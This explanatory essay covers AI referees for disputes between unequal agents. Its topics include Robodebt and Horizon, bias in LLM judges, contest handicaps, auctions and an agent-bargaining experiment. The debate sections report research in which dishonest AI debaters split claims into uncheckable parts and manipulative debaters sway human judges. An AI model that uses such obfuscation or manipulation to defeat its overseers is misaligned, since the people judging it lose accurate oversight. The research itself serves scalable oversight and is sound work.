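In November 2019, the Federal Court declared, with the government's agreement, that averaging could not support a debt claimed from a former student, Deanna Amato. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class action settlement in 2021, he recorded that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

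In July 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that income averaging did not comply with the law, but the scheme went ahead. Tribunal members later rejected individual debts based on averaging. The government did not appeal these decisions, and because they were unpublished, other people with similar debts could not easily use them. Most people therefore had to win their own case against a calculation that the government had good reason to know was unlawful.

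### The Post Office and the presumption that computers work

In Robodebt, the government treated a calculation as proof of a debt. The British Post Office did something similar with Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu that came into use in 1999. When Horizon showed money missing from a branch, the Post Office held the subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible. British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon, and the Post Office itself brought about 700 of the prosecutions.

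Until 2000, anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal trial in England and Wales had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement because it seemed impractical as computers became common. Courts returned to an older presumption that machines work properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. For Horizon, that evidence was mostly in the records of the Post Office and Fujitsu, where subpostmasters could not see it.

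Seema Misra's lawyers asked repeatedly for data on Horizon's faults before her trial in 2010. They did not get the disclosure they needed, and she went to prison while pregnant. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Yorkshire, had no lawyer when the Post Office sued him over a shortfall of about £26,000. The judge held in 2007 that Castleton had signed the branch accounts and therefore had to show they were wrong. He lost, had to pay legal costs of about £321,000, and went bankrupt.

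In 2019, the High Court found that Horizon had contained bugs that could cause false shortfalls, and that its earlier version was "not remotely robust". When the Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in 2021, it said that the Post Office had "effectively sought to reverse the burden of proof" by treating a shortfall on the screen as a real loss and leaving the accused to explain it. The prosecution formally had to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt throughout, but this did not protect the subpostmasters, because the courts accepted the computer's figures as the starting point. In 2024, Parliament passed a law that overturned most of the remaining convictions.

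The phone company's log is also a computer record. If the customer insists that no warning came, the referee should not treat a log entry marked "sent" as decisive until the company discloses known faults in its messaging system and any similar complaints. The referee cannot expect the customer to point to a specific bug, because only the company can see the system.

Marshall, Christie and colleagues proposed a rule of this kind for British courts in 2021. The party relying on a computer record would first disclose known errors, audits and changes to the system. If these raised doubts, that party would have to prove that the record was reliable. From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice held a call for evidence on changing the presumption in criminal cases. It asked how a new rule could cover complex software such as Horizon without requiring proof for every text message, digital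 photograph and breathalyser reading.

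## Reducing the effect of advocacy skill on the verdict

Even when both sides have the evidence, a skilled advocate can make a wrong case sound right. A referee could allow for this by giving less weight to a convincing argument when it comes from a skilled advocate. Suppose that such an advocate sounds convincing in 90 per cent of cases when its client is right and in 70 per cent when its client is wrong. For a weak advocate, the figures are 50 and 10 per cent. If the referee starts from even odds, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a convincing advocate's client is right:

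- for the skilled advocate, 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7), or about 56 per cent;
- for the weak advocate, 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83 per cent.

A convincing case from the skilled advocate tells the referee very little, because that advocate sounds convincing most of the time anyway.

### What a discount for skill does

Suppose the phone company has the skilled advocate and the customer has the weak one. They meet in 200 disputes, and each side is right in 100. If each advocate's performance depends only on whether its own client is right, the disputes divide like this:

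| Who sounds convincing | Company is right | Customer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Only the company | 81 | 35 |
| Both | 9 | 35 |
| Neither | 9 | 15 |
| Only the customer | 1 | 15 |

If a referee ignores skill, it rules for the more convincing side and picks at random when the two sound equally convincing. On average it decides 70 disputes wrongly, 10 against the company and 60 against the customer. If the referee allows for skill, it rules for the customer unless only the company sounds convincing. It then decides 54 wrongly, 19 against the company and 35 against the customer.

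The discount makes the referee more accurate overall, but the company now loses almost twice as often when it is right. In nine of those 19 disputes it argued convincingly and still lost, because the referee discounts convincing arguments from skilled advocates, who often sound convincing when they are wrong. The company cannot avoid the discount in its own case, except perhaps by posing as a weaker party.

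Strictly, the discount should depend on how often an advocate sounds convincing when wrong, which is not the same as skill. Suppose an advocate sounds convincing in 90 per cent of the cases where it is right and 10 per cent of those where it is wrong. If it was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, a referee who finds it convincing should be 90 per cent confident that it is right. But a referee rarely knows these rates, because estimating them requires a record of which past clients were right.

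The alternative is to make it harder for anyone to sound convincing when wrong. If a better procedure cut the skilled advocate's rate of doing so from 70 per cent to 20, a convincing case from that advocate would raise the referee's belief in it to about 82 per cent, almost the same as for the weak advocate. The referee would then hardly need to discount the skilled advocate's case.

### Five methods that need no discount

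| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral restatement | Both filings, which a separate model rewrites in one format | A verdict on the bare claims and evidence | One rewrite per side, and a check by the parties |
| Order-swapping | The same case twice, with a different side first each time | A verdict if the two runs agree, otherwise a tie or a human review | Twice as much judging |
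| Best case for each side | The facts and evidence, from which one model writes both briefs | A verdict on two briefs of similar quality | Two briefs, and time for the parties to correct them |
| Length cap | Filings up to a fixed length | An ordinary verdict | Almost none, unless a party has to leave out something important |
| Panel | The same file, sent to several models | A majority or weighted vote | One more judgment for each added model |

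**Neutral restatement** works best against the influence of formatting. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with formatting such as headings and bullet points. Four of the five strongly preferred the formatted version. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose it 73 to 97 per cent of the time, while two human readers chose it 57 per cent of the time on average.

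Rewriting the parties' words has a less predictable effect. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) tested models that decide remedies from people's own written complaints. Complaints in the style of older, college-educated or better-off people received slightly more generous remedies. Rewriting every complaint in a standard style narrowed some of these gaps but reversed others, and individual decisions remained unstable. The study recommends keeping the original text for human review and auditing the model that rewrites it.

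Style may also be a smaller problem than AI judges' trouble following the reasoning itself. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) took 72 students' maths answers that AI judges had seriously misgraded and rewrote them in a standard format, keeping the reasoning the same. The judges still seriously misgraded 89 per cent of them.

Restating a party's case also cannot add facts the party left out. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) describes an experiment in which lay people and lawyers drafted claims from the same facts, and the lay people were worse at reporting the legally relevant details. A referee should therefore ask about the facts before it restates anything.

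**Order-swapping** reveals unstable verdicts. In Suttle and Lillis's tests, 11 to 58 per cent of outcomes changed. Soumik ran each comparison in both orders and recorded a tie when the verdicts differed. On everyday questions, agreement with human preferences rose slightly for all five models, but the gain was statistically significant only for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On questions where one answer was clearly better but the other was superficially appealing, agreement fell for all five, by up to 11 percentage points, because the ties replaced some correct verdicts.

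A referee can reduce ties by also having the model reason step by step and score each side against fixed criteria, which cut Claude Sonnet 4's ties on the everyday questions from 33 to 13 per cent. But order-swapping only corrects for the effect of order, so a judge that always sides with the better writer still gives the same verdict both times.

**A length cap** helps with only some judges. When Soumik nearly tripled the length of answers without adding facts, Llama 3.3 and the two Gemini models tended to prefer the padded version, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter one. When the shorter version lacked real content, all five judges usually chose the complete one, so a cap that is too tight would remove material the referee can use.

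A cap may also leave much of the skill gap in place, because a strong advocate does not win simply by making more points. In Suttle and Lillis's tests, the strongest advocate, GPT-5.1, averaged 3.8 separate arguments per submission, and the weakest, GPT-4o, averaged 3.7.

**Building the best case for each side** goes further, because one writer chooses and presents the points for both. No published study appears to have tested this method in disputes. Suttle and Lillis's results suggest that choosing points is part of an advocate's skill. GPT-5.1 relied mainly on the wording of the law in 35 per cent of its submissions, compared with 14 per cent for GPT-4o. Submissions that did so won more often, although advocates may turn to other arguments when the wording is against them.

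A referee that writes the briefs itself may do better work for the side it already prefers, so a separate model should write them. That model may still use an argument that a party has good reason to avoid, so each party should be able to correct its own brief or remove points from it.

A panel of judges improves accuracy only if its members make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 70 per cent of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 78 per cent of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3). If the same polished arguments mislead all three, the majority is still right only 70 per cent of the time.

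*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested panels of three to seven judges. After human panels read a debate, weighted voting raised their accuracy from 46 to 65 per cent. No way of combining AI judges significantly improved their accuracy, even with more judges. When similar AI judges discussed a case, those in a correct minority switched to the wrong answer more often than those in a mistaken minority switched to the right one. The pattern reversed on diverse panels. A panel should therefore use different models and record their votes before any discussion.

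### Debate before a weaker judge

All five methods assume that the referee can follow the arguments once they are in a fair form. That may not be true if both parties use frontier models and the referee is weaker than either. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 for a similar problem, how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge, either a person or a model, picks the winner.

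Suppose the company's agent claims that the customer received a warning, and cites a log entry marked "sent". The customer's agent replies that the system also marks messages as "sent" when the network rejects them. The company's agent denies this. The referee then only has to look up one code in the system's manual, rather than understand the whole messaging system. The method relies on the hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose.

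Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about unfamiliar science and technology. About half of the judges started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41 to 58 per cent, while hearing from a single advocate did not help. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79, a drop that could be due to chance.

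### Claims too costly to check

A dishonest debater can win by splitting its argument into parts that nobody can check in reasonable time. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors.

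Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a composite number is prime. It divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false but cannot tell which, so it has to guess which range to challenge. The dishonest debater then splits the chosen range again, and the debate will probably end on a small range that contains no factor. The judge checks that range, finds nothing wrong and picks the wrong winner.

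Prover-estimator debate changes what the opponent has to do:

1. The prover states a conclusion and splits it into subclaims.
2. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims. It does not have to find the false one.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. The two repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach a question simple enough for a person to answer directly.

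The prover earns more the further the estimator's probability is from the truth, but only if it correctly says whether that probability is too high or too low. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither system knows which. The estimator gives each a 10 per cent chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true one, where the estimate is only 10 percentage points off. If the prover does this again, the error shrinks to about one point. A flaw that neither system can locate therefore no longer helps the prover.

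Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win, and that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest one. To win, the honest prover must be able to answer every subclaim correctly. Its argument must also be stable, which means that if each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing, where ρ is small. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, the claim that most studies show this has a ρ of 4. But an argument with 20 steps that must all be right can have a ρ of 20, so a 2 per cent chance of error in each step could mean a 40 per cent chance that the conclusion is wrong. A prover whose only correct argument is this fragile will lose. The first version of the proof defined stability incorrectly, which a revision fixed in July 2026.

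The proof also assumes that the person's final answer is correct and that the estimator has enough computing power. The estimator may need somewhat more than the prover, and the main term in the estimate of the computing power it needs grows eightfold with each extra subclaim per round. The estimator must also be able to consult a system as capable as the prover. A phone customer's cheap agent would not meet that condition if the other party used a frontier model, so the protocol protects the customer only if someone supplies a stronger agent.

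### Biased arguments before human judges

Debate can also go wrong when the judge could check every claim but responds to the presentation instead. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with debates about four detective stories. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one debater used a manipulative style: it kept returning to its opening facts, padded its argument, used technical jargon or relied on logical fallacies.

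Each of 369 people judged one debate. Manipulation shifted their verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the debater who used it, whether that debater was right or wrong. The four styles of manipulation had similar effects, but none was statistically significant on its own. About 59 per cent of people who saw a manipulated debate sided with the manipulative debater. If manipulation had no effect, about half would have done so, because each side used it equally often. Among those who explained their verdict in writing, the figure was 62 per cent (121 of 196).

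The experiment probably overstates the effect of an ordinary rhetorical trick, because Liu and colleagues kept only the manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges. But the debaters did not tailor their arguments to the person judging, as a capable agent could.

Only 30 per cent of the people who saw a manipulated debate correctly identified the manipulative side. Those who did chose that side 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the others, but were no better at finding the culprit. Speaking order also affected accuracy, with judges right 63 per cent of the time when the truthful debater spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. An AI judge can decide the same case afresh in both orders, but a person cannot forget the first reading, so on a human panel some members would have to read one order and some the other.

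People who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the rest. Part of this gap may be due to easier stories, since most of the answers based mainly on physical evidence came from the two stories that people solved most often.

### Debaters of unequal strength

The debaters in these experiments were equally capable, unlike the agents in the phone dispute. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied how good an opponent has to be to help the judge. A strong model answered a programming or logic problem, a critic running on the same model agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct.

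The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five model pairings, mostly by making the judge less likely to accept wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without testing them. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and legal disputes seldom have answers that a program can verify. Still, the results suggest that a customer's agent will add little if it is no better than the referee at finding errors.

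A large gap between the systems also weakens debate as a form of supervision. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared four games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate at a given gap in ability, but success rates fell in all four games as the stronger system improved.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that the two systems work together to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can verify, which relies less on the judge's ability to see through persuasion. But in the phone dispute, a company that benefits from confusion has little reason to cooperate, so the referee would have to require both agents to state exactly where they disagree.

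The service that runs the referee could also ask a separate model, at least as capable as the company's, to look for errors in both parties' cases. In Elasky and colleagues' tests, a single critique provided nearly all the benefit of debate, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. The referee would have to check each objection against the log and the contract, and let both parties answer it.

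## Handicaps in contests and auctions

In the phone dispute, the referee aims to make the parties' skill matter as little as possible. A referee that scores research proposals or runs an auction may instead handicap the stronger party so that both compete harder. *Heterogeneity, leveling the playing field, and affirmative action in contests* (Chowdhury, Esteve-González and Mukherjee, 2023) traces the word "handicap" to "hand in cap", a game in seventeenth-century Britain in which a neutral umpire set the odds between two unequal bettors. By the middle of the eighteenth century, umpires were deciding how much weight each racehorse should carry, so that slower horses had an equal chance.

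### The Tullock contest

Economists often study handicaps with a model that Gordon Tullock published in 1980. In its simplest form, a party's chance of winning is its share of the total effort.

Suppose two firms compete for a research grant worth 1, in millions of euros, and an AI referee scores their proposals. The stronger firm has a frontier model and pays 1 for each unit of effort. The weaker firm pays 3. If they put in efforts x and y, their expected profits are

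stronger firm: x / (x + y) − x

weaker firm: y / (x + y) − 3y

Each firm adds effort until one more unit costs as much as it adds to the expected prize. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

y / (x + y)² = 1 and x / (x + y)² = 3

Dividing the second equation by the first gives x = 3y, so the stronger firm wins 75 per cent of the time. Adding the two equations gives 1 / (x + y) = 4, so total effort is 1/4. The stronger firm contributes 3/16 of a unit and the weaker one 1/16, but both spend the same amount because the weaker firm pays three times as much per unit.

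Now let the referee count each unit of the weaker firm's effort three times. The stronger firm's chance of winning becomes x / (x + 3y), and the two conditions become

3y / (x + 3y)² = 1 and 3x / (x + 3y)² = 3

The stronger firm still puts in three times as much effort, but the triple weight on the weaker firm's effort exactly offsets this, so each firm is equally likely to win. The stronger firm's effort rises to 1/4 and the weaker firm's to 1/12, for a total of 1/3.

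The handicap raises effort because it increases what each firm can gain from working harder. In this model, a firm whose chance of winning is p spends p(1 − p) times the prize. This amount is largest when p is 50 per cent and small when p is near 0 or 1, since a firm that is almost sure to win or lose can do little to change its chances by spending more. The handicap moves both firms' chances towards 50 per cent, so both spend more.

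The table shows what happens at other weights. The last column is the average effort of whichever firm wins.

| Weight on the weaker firm's effort | Stronger firm wins | Spending by each firm | Total effort | Winner's effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no handicap) | 75% | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 1.9 | 61% | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 9 | 25% | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

A weight of 9 produces as little total effort as no handicap, because it makes the contest just as lopsided in the other direction. The referee therefore needs a fairly good measure of how unequal the firms are.

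### Whether unequal opponents really give up

Economists call the loss of effort in unequal contests the discouragement effect. Some of the field evidence that Chowdhury and colleagues review supports it. Professional golfers played worse in tournaments that included Tiger Woods, and in tennis the effect was stronger for the weaker player.

Other results fit the model less well. *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* (2024) found that inequality lowered the performance of the weaker contestant but not of the stronger one. In *Inequality and Competitive Effort*, Fallucchi, Ramalingam and colleagues had people spend resources in two-player Tullock contests and compared unequal budgets, unequal abilities and unequal prizes. Total effort was highest when abilities were unequal, even higher than between equal players, because the disadvantaged players competed aggressively.

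People may compete for reasons the model leaves out, such as pride. An AI agent that strictly maximises its owner's expected profit might follow the model more closely than the people in these experiments did, but none of these studies tested AI agents.

### When full levelling is not the best rule

Fu and Wu (2020) prove in *On the optimal design of biased contests* that even odds maximise total effort when there are two parties and extra effort brings diminishing or constant returns. The best odds change if the organiser has a different goal or more parties take part.

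A buyer often uses only the winning entry, so it gets no value from the loser's work. Fu and Wu show that the rule that maximises the winner's expected effort always leaves the stronger party more likely to win. For the two firms above, this rule sets the weight at about 1.9, which gives the stronger firm a 61 per cent chance of winning. With this weight, the referee gives up a little total effort so that the firm that does more work wins more often.

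With three or more parties, even odds generally do not maximise total effort. Suppose three firms have unit costs of effort of 1, 2 and 3. Without a handicap, the third firm stays out, the first wins two-thirds of the time and total effort is about 0.333. Fu and Wu's formula for the best handicap gives the firms winning chances of 42, 33 and 25 per cent and raises total effort to about 0.417. Equal chances would produce slightly less, about 0.407, because an extra percentage point of winning chance draws more effort from a firm with lower costs. Fu and Wu also find that in contests where effort affects the result differently, the best handicap can make the strongest party the least likely to win.

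The rule that produces the most total effort may even favour the strong. In a more general Tullock contest, the referee raises each party's effort to a power r before comparing the shares. A low r means that luck matters more. Fu and Wu give an example with ten contestants of slightly different strength. The weakest gets about 23 per cent more weight than the strongest when r is 1, but when r is 0.4 the strongest gets more than three times the weight of the weakest. At that lower r, luck has already brought the contestants' chances closer together than is best for total effort, and the extra weight restores some of the favourite's lead.

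Fu and Wu also compare weights with head starts, which add a fixed number of points to a party's score regardless of its effort. For any head start, they construct a weight that produces the same winning chances and more effort, because a party has to work to benefit from a weight. This result holds for contests that involve some luck. In an all-pay auction, a contest that the highest effort always wins, a head start can do better.

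A referee can also narrow the odds without favouring anyone, by changing how sharply effort decides the result, which is measured by r. Chowdhury and colleagues report that total effort is highest when r is about 1.38 if one party values the prize twice as much as the other, but 0.86 if it values the prize six times as much. A lower r gives luck a larger role, which keeps a very weak party in the contest. A longer match has the opposite effect, because chance evens out.

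### Rules that do not name the weaker party

Giving one named firm a weight of three will look like favouritism to its opponent, and it fails if the referee picks the wrong firm. Fan, Kuang and Lu (2026), in *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players*, calculated how much of the parties' effort a referee loses if its prize rule must ignore their identities and give both the same prize for the same number of wins.

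In this model, two parties compete in several rounds at once, for example on seven technical criteria that a buyer uses to compare two engines. Each round is a separate Tullock contest, and the referee announces beforehand how the prize will depend on the number of rounds each party wins.

The best blind rule is a majority with a tie margin. A party that wins by a large enough margin gets the whole prize, and otherwise the two split it equally. In five rounds, for instance, a party that wins 4–1 might get everything, while 3–2 counts as a draw. Similarly, under Chile's former electoral system, a list won both seats in a two-seat district only if it got more than twice the runner-up's votes.

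If the referee may name the weaker party, the best rule is a majority with a headstart, which credits that party with some wins before the contest begins. With a headstart of two in a seven-round contest, the stronger party needs five actual wins and the weaker one only three.

The rules differ in when one more win changes the prize. Under a simple majority in seven rounds, it does so only for a party that has won exactly three of the other six. If the parties are not too unequal, three is also the most likely number, so a simple majority puts the reward where it motivates most. A much stronger party will more often have won four of the other six, so the reward motivates it most at the step from four wins to five. A headstart for the weaker party puts the whole reward at that step. A blind rule can put only half of it there, because the same terms must apply to the weaker party. The other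 half falls at the stronger party's step from two wins to three, where the weaker party would otherwise reach five.

Fan and colleagues prove that with an odd number of rounds n, the blind rule loses no effort as long as the weaker party's unit cost is at most e², or about 7.4, times the stronger party's. With an even number of rounds, it loses some effort whenever the parties are unequal. The loss never exceeds half. The proof requires r to be at most 1/n.

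Under that condition, luck largely decides each round. The table gives Fan and colleagues' results for seven rounds and the corresponding cost ratios when r is 1/7.

| Stronger party wins each round | Ratio of unit costs | Best blind rule | Best rule that names the weaker party | Effort kept by the blind rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 4 | Four wins take the prize | Four wins take the prize | 100% |
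| 65% | 76 | Four wins take the prize | Stronger needs five wins, weaker three | 72% |
| 70% | 377 | Five wins take the prize, otherwise a split | Stronger needs five wins, weaker three | 59% |

A party with a quarter of its opponent's costs wins only 55 per cent of rounds here. If the better proposal nearly always wins on each criterion, r is far higher and the theorem does not apply. Fan and colleagues do not compare prize rules beyond the limit because they cannot guarantee that every rule leads to a stable pattern of effort there.

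The theorem also covers only ways of awarding the prize, such as a tie margin or a headstart, which don't change the chance of winning each round. A weight on effort does change that chance, so the theorem doesn't cover it. In a single-round contest, the best blind prize rule is as good as the best named one, yet tripling the weight of the weaker firm's effort in the grant contest raised total effort by a third. The theorem therefore implies that a referee can often divide a prize without asking who is weak, but not that a blind rule does as well as every kind of handicap.

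A referee can also limit the handicap to ties, by awarding them to the weaker party. *Optimal tie-breaking rules* (Goel and Goyal, 2023) studies two-party contests in which ties become more likely as the parties' efforts get closer, and finds that both parties work harder when ties go to the weaker one. The stronger party then has to win outright, while the weaker party can win by catching up.

Under a scoring rule that produces a tie a third of the time when efforts are equal, one of their formulas gives the two grant firms a total effort of 0.32 if ties go to the weaker firm, 0.24 if a coin decides them and 0.16 if they go to the stronger firm. In this example, giving ties to the weaker firm is mathematically the same as counting its effort twice. The stronger firm still wins 60 per cent of the time, and total effort is almost as high as with the full handicap. A losing firm may find a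 tie-break easier to accept than a rule that triples its rival's score.

### Myerson's biased auction

A handicap can also raise revenue, which is usually what an auctioneer wants. *Optimal Auction Design* (Myerson, 1981) works out which auction earns the most for a seller who does not know what the bidders would pay.

Suppose a weak bidder values an object at some amount between 0 and 1, and a strong bidder at some amount between 0 and 2, with every amount in each range equally likely. The object is worth nothing to the seller. It is easiest to begin with a single bidder whose value lies between 0 and b. At a price of t, the chance of a sale is q = (b − t) / b, so the price can be written as b(1 − q) and expected revenue is

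price × chance of a sale = bq(1 − q)

If the seller lowers the price a little, a sale becomes more likely, but a bidder who would have paid more now pays less. The net gain for each extra unit of q is the derivative, b(1 − 2q), which equals 2t − b. Myerson calls this the bidder's priority level, and the seller earns most by giving the object to the bidder with the highest level.

For a weak bidder with value w, the priority is 2w − 1. For a strong bidder with value s, it is 2s − 2. The strong bidder should win only if

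2s − 2 > 2w − 1, which means s > w + 1/2

The strong bidder must therefore beat the weak one by 1/2. The winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won, so neither bidder gains by misstating its value. For example, if the weak bidder offers 0.8, the strong one must bid more than 1.3 to win, and then pays 1.3 instead of the 0.8 it would have paid without the margin. Myerson explains that this discrimination discourages a strong bidder with a high value from pretending to have a lower one.

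To isolate the effect of the margin, compare this with an ordinary auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid:

| | Ordinary auction | With the margin of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong bidder wins | 75% | 50% |
| Average revenue | 5/12 (0.42) | 13/24 (0.54) |
| Average value of the object to the winner | 13/12 (1.08) | 49/48 (1.02) |
| Strong bidder's average profit | 0.58 | 0.27 |
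| Weak bidder's average profit | 0.08 | 0.21 |

Revenue rises by 30 per cent. But in a quarter of all auctions, the object goes to the bidder who values it less, which lowers its average value to the winner by about 6 per cent. The weak bidder gains, though only because favouring it earns the seller more.

Myerson's full solution also sets minimum prices, 1/2 for the weak bidder and 1 for the strong one, because the seller should not sell to anyone with a negative priority. This raises average revenue to about 0.65, but the seller keeps the object a quarter of the time, even though both bidders want it and the seller has no use for it. A public body that sells land or radio frequencies might reasonably refuse to leave them unsold for this reason.

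### Bid preferences for small firms

Myerson's model assumes that the strong bidder takes part whatever the rules are. California's road-building programme shows what can happen when strong bidders can stay out. The state gives small businesses a 5 per cent bid preference on projects it funds alone, but none on projects with federal aid. If a small firm bids $1.04 million and a large one bids $1 million, the state treats the small firm's bid as about $988,000 for comparison. The small firm wins and receives its full $1.04 million.

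In theory, such a preference can save the government money, because large firms have to bid lower to win. Marion (2007), in *Are bid preferences benign*, compared projects with and without the preference and found that costs were 3.8 per cent higher with it. He attributes the increase to large, lower-cost firms choosing not to bid.

Marion estimated the firms' costs to measure the loss from giving work to less efficient builders. For a fixed set of bidders, the loss was about 0.1 per cent of procurement costs. It rose to 3.6 per cent, or 27 cents for each extra dollar that went to small businesses, once he included the large firms that no longer took part. In his simulations, the 5 per cent preference would have been close to the best level if it had not affected which firms took part.

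*Bid Preference Programs and Participation in Highway Procurement Auctions* (Krasnokutskaya and Seim, 2011) studied the same Californian programme by modelling both whether firms bid and how much they bid. It also found that accounting for firms' decisions to participate significantly changes the assessment of bid preferences. A referee that tests a handicap by replaying old bids under new rules would miss this effect, because the replay keeps the same bidders.

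A set-aside goes further than a preference because it excludes large firms. Chowdhury and colleagues give one theoretical argument for doing this, which is that a very strong contestant in an all-pay auction can discourage the others so much that they give up. If three contestants value the prize at 10, 2 and 2, their total effort averages 1.2, and excluding the strongest raises it to 2. But when luck also plays a part, as in the simple Tullock contest, excluding a strong contestant never increases total effort.

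Athey, Coey and Levin (2013), in *Set-Asides and Subsidies in Auctions*, studied US Forest Service timber sales, some of which were set aside for small firms. They estimated that the set-asides brought in more small firms but substantially reduced revenue and efficiency. They also estimated that letting everyone bid and subsidising the small firms instead would raise both the government's revenue and the small firms' profits, and would eliminate almost all of the efficiency loss.

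The two programmes' results are compatible because the timber study compares a subsidy with a ban on large firms, while the Californian one compares a preference with no help. Together, the studies suggest that a referee meant to produce more small winners should prefer a modest advantage to exclusion, and should check whether the strong bidders keep taking part.

### What a handicap would do in a dispute

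These handicaps increase effort or revenue, neither of which is the aim in a dispute. Suppose the 900-euro phone dispute were a Tullock contest in which arguing costs the customer three times as much as the company. Without a handicap, each side would spend about 169 euros and the customer would win 25 per cent of the time. If the referee tripled the weight of the customer's arguments, each side would spend 225 euros and the customer would win half the time.

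The extra 112 euros would buy better proposals in a research competition, but here most of it would pay for more argument about a single log entry. Chowdhury and colleagues similarly point out that whether more effort is desirable depends on what the effort is for.

A referee deciding a question of fact also shouldn't aim for even odds, because the finding should depend on the log and the contract. The weight of three depends only on the two sides' costs, so it would be the same whichever side was right. A discount for a skilled advocate is different because it depends on how much the referee can learn about the merits from that advocate's argument.

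Even in a contest, a full handicap hides which firm is better. Under the triple weight, the two grant firms each win half of their contests, although one always does three times as much work as the other. A later buyer who looked only at their records would think they were equally good.

If the handicap is based on past results, a firm may also hold back early to get easier terms later. Chowdhury and colleagues describe Meyer's model of a two-round contest between equal parties, in which favouring the first-round loser in the second round weakens the incentive to win the first. In that model, slightly favouring the first-round winner produces the most effort.

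An AI referee that scores bids can avoid some of this concealment by publishing each bidder's score with and without the handicap. Everyone can then see when the handicap changed who won, and how much quality or money the buyer gave up as a result.

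## Supervising bargains between unequal AI agents

A referee may have a role when the two sides' agents in the phone dispute haggle over a goodwill credit, even though either side can refuse a bad offer. An experiment at Anthropic suggests that people can agree to a worse deal, and be content with it, without knowing that their agent was the weaker one.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in December 2025 when 69 employees let Claude agents trade their belongings. Claude first asked each person what they wanted to buy or sell, at what price, and how their agent should negotiate. Each agent had $100 to spend, and the agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting the employees.

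Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. The participants did not know that the models differed. Only one of the all-Opus markets led to real exchanges, and it produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

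Anthropic compared sales of the same items across the four markets and estimated that an Opus seller got $2.68 more per item than a Haiku seller, and that an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12. On these estimates, an item would cost $5.13 more when Opus sells it to Haiku than when Haiku sells it to Opus. The two effects nearly cancel when both sides use the same model. In one case, the same buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bike when a Haiku agent sold it and $65 when an Opus agent did.

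The participants did not notice the difference. They rated the fairness of individual deals on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant fair to both parties. Deals averaged 4.05 for Opus agents and 4.06 for Haiku agents. People were slightly more satisfied with Opus, but the difference could be due to chance. Anthropic also asked participants to rank their results from all four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, which could also be due to chance. Ordinary customers cannot make this comparison because they see only one result.

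Everyone had consented to an AI bargaining for them, and most said they would do it again, so a referee that relied on consent, complaints or satisfaction surveys would have missed the gap. People also could not close the gap with better instructions. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set.

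The participants were volunteers from an AI company who traded with colleagues, and the market was not especially competitive. Only 52 finished the survey, which may be too few to detect a modest difference in satisfaction. The price estimates cover only completed deals, so they may overstate Opus's skill at haggling if it was better at finding good opportunities. Because Anthropic assigned the models at random, the experiment is good evidence that the model matters, but the dollar amounts may not apply to a customer bargaining with a company.

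### What the stronger agent gains

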